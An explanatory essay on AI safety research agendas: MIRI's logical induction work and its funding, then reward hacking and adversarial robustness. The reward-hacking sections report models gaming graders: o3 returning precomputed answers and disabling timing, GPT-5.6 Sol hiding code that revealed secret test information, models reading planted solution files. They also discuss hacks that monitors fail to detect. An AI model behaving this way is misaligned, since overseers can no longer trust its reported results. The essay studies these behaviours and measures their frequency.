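- A *trader* is a rule that looks at the prices up to and including today's and places orders to buy and sell. The size of each order has to vary continuously with the prices.
- The trader is *efficiently computable* if working out its strategy for day n takes a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
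- To decide whether it *exploits* the market, one values its cash and shares each day in every "world", meaning every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent, by elementary logic, with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. In symbols, if Tᵢ stands for the trades of day i and W(·) for their value in world W, the set of all values W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is bounded below and unbounded above.

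Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the most the trader could have lost before then is $49.50. From that day every share is worth a dollar, and the trader's gain grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so it exploits the market. A trader that made money only by betting ten times as much in every round would not count as exploiting the market, because its possible losses are unlimited.

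Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately, and the market sells shares of φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10. To avoid repeating such losses forever, the market's prices must eventually reflect how sentences are related.

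The continuity condition handles paradoxical sentences, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who bought this sentence at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any price from 50 cents up would trade at every price the market could set. If the trader's orders instead change continuously with the price, they must pass through zero between the prices at which it buys and those at which it sells, so there is a price at which it doesn't trade.

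The same idea is behind the main theorem, which is that for any such proof process, some computable market meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues combine the possible traders into one "supertrader", adding more each day, and compute prices at which it can't make unlimited gains.

### What follows from the criterion

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the result, gives the intuition. If a pattern in mathematics is easy to compute and the prices don't reflect it, some trader can make money from it. If no such trader can exploit the market, its prices must therefore come to reflect the pattern.

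The theorem on proofs shows how this works. If a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on is easy to write down, the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Suppose the price kept falling below $1 by more than some fixed amount ε. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, take a profit of at least ε and start again. Its profits would grow without limit while it never had more than about a dollar at risk, which the criterion rules out.

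A logical inductor is any market that meets the criterion. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run as its input n grows, a logical inductor comes to assign high probability, by day n, to the output on input n being one of those three. It does this long before anyone could finish running the program, and even if no general proof exists that the program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, it comes to assign each possible digit a probability of about 10%. Its prices also settle down over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability.

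Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They built the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. This is good evidence that the definition captures something real, because the ten properties did not have to be built in separately.

The result has serious gaps. A reasoner that has seen every instance of a general claim confirmed should approach certainty about the claim. The algorithm lacks this property, and no computable method can have it and also be consistent in the limit. The algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to decide which questions to work on. Most of the guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long an inductor takes to learn a pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues call their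 own algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Logical induction is about the best evidence the agenda produced that its problems were tractable. According to the paper, people could not previously agree on what would count as a satisfactory solution. Afterwards they had a definition, an existence proof and a list of consequences that any mathematician could check. But the proofs don't establish how much closer the result brings anyone to a safe AI. Soares and Fallenstein had argued that other topics on their list depended on a theory of logical uncertainty, so the result is at most one prerequisite for those topics.

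### What outside reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to find out whether the programme was worth funding. MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months, four of them on logical uncertainty. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, to show what another hire might contribute. Two of four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the first four papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, was still unpublished and confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed it, after a presentation in person. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda as a whole.

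The reviewers found the progress "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisors' discussion suggested that the total output was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They made an exception for a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on computer-checked proofs. A draft by Vanessa Kosoy got very mixed reviews.

The advisors generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Some thought solutions could be valuable but progress would be difficult. Open Philanthropy was less confident in its low opinion of the agenda's relevance than in its assessment of progress.

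MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, the reviews are weak evidence either way. It would also mean that experts in neighbouring fields can't recognise success in this one even after a careful reading. That is a problem for tractability, because a funder can hardly tell such a field from one that is making no progress. The reviewers' judgements of relevance are harder to dismiss, because they concern what a solution would be good for.

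Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) described as the largest grant it had received. Open Philanthropy had decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. The funder's reasons had a lot to do with uncertainty and neglectedness. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and other funders were unlikely to step in if it was better than it looked. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisors and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

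A year later Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half the institute's budget. Its main new reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. It had also made other AI safety grants by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of most of its advisors' opinions, but it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That is a good reason to give more in terms of expected value, but a weak basis for judging tractability, since one reader's enthusiasm about one paper helped raise the annual grant to two and a half times its previous size. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes a further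 grant of $2,652,500 over two years.

### MIRI's changes of strategy

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, about systems developed from current machine learning, which was to take half of the institute's research time. MIRI later gave this agenda a lower priority, and the people working on it left.

In November 2018 Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the purpose of all its research as "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He also announced new research directions, begun in 2017, that sought ways to build AI that would be easier to understand from the start than deep learning. Their results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", so outsiders lost most of their chance to judge whether that work was succeeding. MIRI continued its work on agent foundations alongside these new directions.

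By December 2020 MIRI was reporting limited progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017, and its research leaders were looking for more promising ones. Those directions belonged to a newer, mostly secret programme, while the smaller agent foundations group continued to publish. People sometimes mistake this for MIRI declaring agent foundations a failure.

In its January 2024 strategy statement, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to stop the race to build more powerful systems. The agent foundations team left MIRI later that year. MIRI's leaders still considered the team's work worthwhile but no longer expected it to progress fast enough.

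### Unimportant, intractable or too slow

Critics of agent foundations make at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Some say the problems are unimportant because real AI systems are neural networks and look nothing like the idealised agents in the theorems, and the 2016 advisors leaned towards this view. The objection is fair for theories that assume unlimited computing power or an agent separate from its environment, but less so for this agenda, which set out to remove both assumptions. The experts surveyed in 2025 also did not rate the subject as unimportant.

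Others say the problems are intractable, so more researchers would achieve little. The modest output that the reviewers saw in 2016 supports this view, and in 2025 Open Philanthropy still gave low tractability as a reason for its high bar on conceptual research. Logical induction counts against the strongest version of the claim, because it turned a vague question into a theorem. But it was only one of the agenda's topics, and none of the others has produced a result as complete.

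The third claim, that the problems can't be solved in time, is the one MIRI made in 2024. It depends on when powerful AI arrives as well as on the research. For example, if each step in developing a theory builds on the one before, doubling the staff might only cut the time needed from twenty years to fifteen. That would be a good use of money if there were no deadline, but if the theory had to be ready in ten years, the extra staff would achieve nothing unless partial results were useful. A policy of halting AI development for a long time would therefore make the third claim much weaker but leave the first two unchanged.

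By late 2026 the condition in the advisors' 2016 judgement looked much more likely to hold, because deep learning was behind all the leading AI systems and ten of the twenty years remained. So far their scepticism about practical relevance has held up better than the hope that theory would be ready first, though this doesn't settle whether the theory would have been useful if it had been ready.

### Kosoy's reply and later work

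Kosoy, whose draft had divided the reviewers in 2016, does not accept MIRI's withdrawal as evidence against the subject. She attributes it to the institute's particular methods and general pessimism. Her own programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, also looks for a mathematical theory of agents, but it relies less on formal logic and more on computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computation a learner needs. One institute's failure is limited evidence about a whole field, especially when so few people have worked in it. But Kosoy has a stake in the question, so the results her methods produce will be a better test than her opinion.

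In 2025 Alexander Appel and Kosoy published a paper on learners whose hypotheses are all incomplete descriptions of the environment. Standard guarantees usually assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment correctly. An agent smaller than the world it lives in can't meet this assumption, because it has no room for a full description. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis assigns to each decision a set of probability distributions over outcomes. At each step the environment may pick any distribution from that set, even in the way that is worst for the learner.

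They then proved upper and lower bounds on regret, the gap between the reward the learner gets and the reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. The bounds don't meet, but they are close enough to show for which sets of hypotheses a learner can keep its regret growing more slowly than time, at a power-law rate, so that its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. This partly answers the 2014 agenda's question of how an agent inside the world can learn about it. Unlike many of the guarantees for logical inductors, the result covers how fast the agent learns, though not how much computation the learning would take.

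Other theorists are also still working, including the Alignment Research Center and John Wentworth, who argues that the field neglects its hard problems. Funding comes from more varied sources than in 2016, when one funder's opinion could decide how many people MIRI hired. UK AISI's fund, which was making awards in 2026, also covers theoretical topics. Such funders mostly back separate, well-defined questions, many of them from established fields such as complexity theory. These proposals are easier to review than MIRI's were, but it may still be hard to find a reviewer for a question that belongs to no established field, such as how to specify the diamond-maker's goal.

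## Reward hacking and the 2016 list of concrete problems

The four technical advisors who reviewed MIRI's results for Open Philanthropy in 2016 also wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) that year, with John Schulman and Dan Mané. The paper sets out five problems that machine learning researchers could start on at once.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focused on problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems of the time. It argued that people could productively discuss accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designer did not intend, without invoking superintelligence, which often led to vague speculation. It also argued that accidents were likely to matter more as AI systems became more autonomous, as agents and their surroundings became more complex, and as reinforcement learning (RL) improved.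 In RL, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards.

The 2016 list and MIRI's agenda both cite the experiment that was meant to produce an oscillator but produced a radio. Soares and Fallenstein saw it as a reason not to rely on testing alone, while Amodei and colleagues treated it as one example of reward hacking. They thought researchers should try to reproduce reward hacking in experiments, because earlier work on it had been mostly theoretical.

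### What became of the five problems

The paper illustrates each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

- **Avoiding side effects.** The robot should not knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. Researchers devised several penalties and incentives, such as the one in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), but tested them largely in small simulated worlds. The example of practical progress in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) is a method that avoids side effects "to some degree".
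- **Avoiding reward hacking.** A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might simply close its eyes. This became a common problem in commercial AI systems.
- **Scalable oversight.** People can't inspect every office in detail, so the robot has to learn from limited checks. This grew into a research field, which includes work on debate.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot may experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still lists the problem and uses the same mop to explain it.
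- **Robustness to distributional shift.** A robot trained in offices should behave sensibly in a factory. Later lists usually treat this as part of a broader category of robustness, alongside newer topics such as monitoring.

Reward hacking is the best test of the list's approach because researchers have studied it both in toy environments and in the most capable models available.

### Proxy reward and true reward

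A designer who trains an agent has to write down a score, called the proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which is what the designer wants but which often nobody can write down. Reward hacking happens when an agent gets a high proxy reward without doing what the proxy was meant to encourage.

*Concrete Problems* describes a cleaning robot whose designer rewards it for using bleach, because the robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more successfully. Suppose, with invented figures, that using x litres earns a proxy reward of x, while the true value is 10x − x² because too much bleach causes damage.

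| Litres used (proxy reward) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 9 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 9 | −11 |

Training pushes the robot towards the right of the table. Up to five litres, each increase in the proxy also improves the office. After that the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is an example of Goodhart's law. By eleven litres, the owner would have been better off with no robot. Someone who checked only up to five litres would have concluded that the proxy was good.

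Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy, such as going from five litres to seven, looks better by one measure and makes things worse by the other.

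"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" shows how hard it is to find a safe proxy. Suppose a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic (true reward 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (true reward 2). A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom can't reverse the true ranking in this way, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

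Even this proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans only the attic has a higher proxy reward than one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time (1 against 0.9), but a lower true reward (1 against 1.9). Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when every randomised policy is allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

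The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it concerns whether a harmful change of policy exists, and training may never make that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under some starting policy. If the bleach robot started at three litres, it would be reward hacking only above seven. At six it would be using too much, but the office would still be better off than before training.

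Researchers who test language models mostly use a looser standard than either of these, counting the runs in which a model cheated. A coding model could cheat in 5% of runs and still be far more useful than it was before training, so a high cheating rate doesn't show that the training did more harm than good.

### The boat race

The best-known early case of reward hacking is from 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets again and again. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet according to the journalist James Meigs it outscored human players by 20%.

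DeepMind (2020) explained the result as a failure of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based". Roughly, that means the boat gains reward for progress along the course and loses the same amount when it reverses, so a full circle earns nothing. This fix requires a designer who can define progress at every point.

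*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned this kind of failure into a set of standard tests. The agent moves around a small grid and sees one reward, while the experimenter scores it on a separate, hidden performance function. Two ordinary RL algorithms learned to get the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden function. This was expected, as the paper acknowledges, because neither algorithm could detect the difference between the two. Researchers could use the tests to try out remedies, but not to learn how often the problem would arise in systems that people use.

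### Language models trained on code

Developers now train language models by RL on programming tasks, where the reward usually depends on whether the model's code passes a set of tests, a proxy for whether the program is correct. The model can often run commands and read files, so there are many more ways to pass the tests than there are for a boat to collect points in a game.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, documented reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR found that OpenAI's o3 model hacked the reward in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, including all 21 runs of one task. On HCAST, a broader set of software tasks, it found reward hacking in only 0.7% of runs. One possible reason for the difference is that the model could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. In a task that asked for fast numerical code,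 o3 wrote a program that found the answer the grader had already computed, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that would have timed the work properly.

The boat's controller had no concept of a race, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong, but a language model can describe what its user wants. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the numerical task matched the user's intention, it answered no every time. This makes it much less plausible that current models cheat because they misunderstand the task, which is one of the more hopeful explanations of reward hacking.

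The best comparison for judging whether RL itself causes reward hacking comes from Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026). In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, they built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The scoring program checks only that every summary has the right format, so a model that invents the missing summary passes. In four pairs of open models, the version with RL training in reasoning gamed its task more often than the version without it, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

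The comparison is imperfect because some of the earlier models were too weak to reach the point where they could cheat. But cheating learned in one setting does seem to carry over to others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained models in a small artificial environment where the models could override the program that checked their answers. On an ordinary coding benchmark, the models then cheated in a different way, by writing the expected outputs of visible tests into their code. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests showed exploit-like behaviour. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that models look for leaked answers even when none can leak, mostly on the hardest tasks.

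### How cheating changed a measurement

METR's main measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
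| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent setup. For example, in its intermediate submissions, it hid code that revealed information about a task's secret tests.

None of the three rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure is fair to a user who wanted the work done honestly, but it may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving the runs out, which seems neutral, removes all data on several of the most informative long tasks. Long tasks were already scarce, with only five of the suite's 228 tasks designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

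METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR states that this did not change its conclusions. The episode matters to the choice of research problems because many of them depend on automatic scores, and fast feedback from a score is misleading if the model games it.

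### What reduces it

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to cheat. METR tried this with o3 in 2025, on the task where every run had involved cheating, and found almost no effect. Even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. A participant in a project sprint at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, did a small replication with a similar task and found cheating in all ten runs. Clearer instructions didn't help, but a one-line threat of disqualification reduced cheating to three runs in ten. The threat isn't a remedy to rely on yet, because the samples are small and there is no explanation of why it worked.

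*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reported a larger experiment that found a clearer pattern. The researchers placed a folder containing the solution and the tests in each of 89 programming tasks. File-system monitors recorded every time a model opened these files, so nobody had to judge whether it had cheated. The table shows how often each model opened them under increasingly specific warnings.

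| Model | No warning | Some vulnerability may exist | An information leak may exist | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

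For four of the five models, the general warning roughly halved the rate of cheating, and naming the forbidden files almost eliminated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more with the general warning than with no warning. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a developer can tell a model not to cheat but doesn't know in advance which vulnerabilities to name.

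The first column needs some caution because the note in the folder explains what the files are for but, as printed in the paper, does not forbid opening them. In one run with no warning, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, reported that it had done so, and offered to redo the work without it. This is quite different from secretly altering a grader. The rates also depend heavily on which kind of cheating a benchmark makes possible. The four models that Roth and colleagues tested cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task description, but at most 2% of the time on another benchmark, EvilGenie.

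Training against the behaviour would be a more fundamental remedy than a warning, but results so far are discouraging. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then applied RL in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Without the constitution, this RL raised the model's cheating rate on one set of impossible coding tasks from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it during the RL did not reduce the cheating.

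The constitution had some lasting benefit, since these models still cheated less on short written tasks, though not in the coding environments. But automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating on the coding tasks. METR had warned of a related danger in 2025: developers who penalise every hack a monitor detects may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. It preferred that developers use detected hacks to repair the scoring program. Each repair removes the reward for one exploit, but someone has to find that exploit first.

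### Easier to study, but not necessarily easier to solve

Reward hacking is far more tractable than it was in 2016 by most of the criteria researchers use. Amodei and colleagues had to suggest building special environments in which an agent could deceive its own sensors. Ten years later, Roth and colleagues could collect 2,225 runs of leading models on realistic tasks, each with an objective result, for about $2,500 in computing costs.

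Reward hacking has become easier to study largely because models now exhibit it, which doesn't mean that a solution is closer. Having more examples is little evidence of how much the problem would shrink with further work. High cheating rates in 2026 don't prove that the research failed either, because developers were using much more reinforcement learning at the same time, and nobody knows what the rates would have been without the research. The experiments do show that developers can largely suppress an exploit they can name, but developers have much weaker means against exploits that nobody has anticipated.

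"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described reward hacking as ready for experiments but also warned that fully solving it "seems very difficult". A funder who took the first judgement as a prediction of a full solution would have misread the paper.

Some parts of the toy work of the 2010s held up better than others. Its central prediction, that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, was correct. Researchers also still use its experimental designs. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), models train on a leaky evaluator while a strict one audits their work without affecting the reward. This applies the gridworlds' design, which pairs a visible reward with a hidden measure, to code. The planted folders of 2026 are a version of the "trip wires" that Amodei and colleagues proposed, which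 are vulnerabilities introduced deliberately to detect when an agent exploits them.

The early remedies have transferred less well. Potential-based shaping works for a boat on a known course, but no one can specify in advance what progress towards every correct program looks like. Another idea from 2016 was to cap the maximum reward, but HCAST scores are already capped at 1, and o3 still sometimes cheated on those tasks. A toy agent also could not have shown what happens when a system understands an instruction not to cheat and ignores it.

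Amodei and colleagues also foresaw that a capable enough agent might recognise trip wires and exploit something less obvious instead. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If evaluators catch later models cheating much less often, they will have to find out whether the models have stopped cheating or have become better at hiding it.

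## Adversarial robustness: progress against a clear measure

Image classifiers are much easier to judge than language models that may be gaming their reward. A classifier assigns a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture, and people know the right answer. Around 2013 researchers noticed that changes too small for a person to see could make an otherwise accurate classifier choose the wrong label. Robustness to these changes can be measured by counting how often a classifier still chooses the right label.

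### The training objective

Many early defences targeted particular attacks, which left open what else might get through. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the guarantee they wanted and wrote it as a single objective:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

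- x is a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is a change to the picture.
- S is the set of changes an attacker may make. On the most popular benchmark, an attacker may move every colour value in the picture by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.
- L is the loss, a number that is high when the network with parameters θ gives the correct label a low probability. "Max over δ" picks the allowed change that does the most damage.
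- E takes the average of this worst-case loss over all the pictures the network might see.
- "Min over θ" is the training itself, which adjusts the parameters until the average is as low as possible.

Ordinary training uses the same formula without the max. In an invented example, one network has a loss of 0.1 on a picture and 3.0 on the picture's worst allowed variant, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.6. The first network has the lower loss under ordinary training, but the second has the lower loss under this objective.

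Adversarial training solves the objective approximately. At each step, the computer searches for a change to each training picture that raises the network's loss, then trains the network to give the altered picture its correct label. The loss has many separate peaks, so the search might stop at a low one and miss more damaging changes. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the peaks it reached had nearly the same height. They concluded that the problem was "tractable after all" and that their results suggested "secure neural networks are within reach".

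"Tractable" here means that a computer can find a good approximate solution to the optimisation problem. This claim is narrower than saying that more research would soon make networks secure, and the evidence for it was better. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten classes, labelled 46% of the altered pictures correctly. They published their code and invited others to attack the networks. By then the problem met most of the working criteria for tractability, including a plan for working on it, quick experiments and a score that outsiders could check.

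### Certified defence

A failed attack shows only that one search found no damaging change. A certified defence comes with a proof that no such change exists within some distance of the original picture. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact guarantee for a simple method that others had proposed.

Randomised smoothing can start from any classifier. It makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and asks the classifier to label each copy. The final answer is the most common label. If the classifier gives that label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, no change shorter than R can alter the answer, where

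R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof works because changing the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the probability of each label can't change much. With only two labels, a change of length d can lower the winning label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) at worst, where Φ(z) is the fraction of the bell curve below z. In the example, a change of length 0.3 leaves the winner with at least 75%, while a change of 0.64 could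 bring it down to 50%, where the answer might flip. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone. Users have to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which they can set.

A radius of 0.64 allows a change of 163 steps out of 255 to a single colour value. The same radius allows less than half a step per value if the change is spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The usual benchmark for ImageNet pictures allows four steps for every value, about ten times as much.

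More noise increases the radius for given probabilities, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier at a radius of 0.5 was certifiably correct on 49% of pictures and had an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, these figures fell to 12% and 44%. Certification therefore gives researchers a guarantee that testing can't, but so far only for small changes and with a large loss of accuracy.

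### Defences that failed when others tested them

By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard to find out. It ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can check every allowed change when the network is large, so evaluators search for changes that cause errors and report the share of pictures still labelled correctly. The true robust accuracy is equal to or lower than this figure, and a weak search makes a defence look better than it is.

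Croce and colleagues ran the same automated tests on every model, and almost all scored lower than in their original papers. The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 includes five published defences with a robust accuracy between 0% and 7.4%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Three of the five had appeared at leading conferences. The leaderboard isn't a random sample of the literature, so it doesn't give a failure rate for all 3,000 papers. But Cohen and colleagues had already reported that most defences without a proof of robustness later failed against stronger attacks.

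Even the standard tests can overstate robustness. In 2024 a new method scored 75.28% on them, which would have been a record, but it scored only 73.10% on tests adapted to it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists it as the most robust model, at the higher figure.

RobustBench excludes some kinds of defence because standard tests can't assess them well, including any classifier that answers partly at random. This rules out randomised smoothing, one of the field's few methods with a proof of robustness, so a funder who looked only at the leaderboard would miss it.

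### A decade of scores

For each year, the table gives the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 among the models published that year. Each model's robust accuracy is its lowest score in any evaluation. Ordinary accuracy is the same model's score on unaltered pictures.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
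| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The 2018 entry is the method of Mądry and colleagues. Nearly all the improvement since then has come from refining adversarial training, often with much more training data, some of it generated by other models. A normally trained network on the same leaderboard classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly, but 0% under attack. Accuracy under attack is therefore one safety score that hasn't improved merely because classifiers became more accurate. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance" for a similar reason.

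Progress has slowed. Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 percentage points between the 2018 and 2020 entries, but by only 8 in the next four years. The 2024 record still stood in April 2026. All 98 robust models that Bunzel took from this leaderboard date from 2018 to 2024, so progress may have slowed partly because researchers turned to other problems. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy is only about 43%.

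Robust models also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel found that they were 12 points less accurate on average than the best ordinary model, which has an accuracy of 99.5%. The gap was 7.6 points against ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The record holder is about 6 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but its error rate is 6.3% instead of 0.5%, so it makes more than twelve times as many mistakes. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models are 13 points less accurate on average than the best ordinary one.

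### What it would cost to close the gap

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the current record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of data, then fitted curves that predict robustness from these factors. The curves flatten near 90%. They estimate that humans also score about 90%, and that matching them would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

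Their own record model used more than 10²¹ operations. If the curves are right, the remaining 17 points would need nearly a billion times as much computing, or about thirty doublings, each worth little more than half a point. Problems with returns that low are at the bottom of the hundredfold range that Kwa considers normal. But computing power is only one input to research. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by a point with a model less than a third of the size and no extra computing for training, because they chose the model size and the amount of data better. They conclude that the field needs better algorithms and designs, and extrapolating from existing methods doesn't reveal how hard those will be to find.

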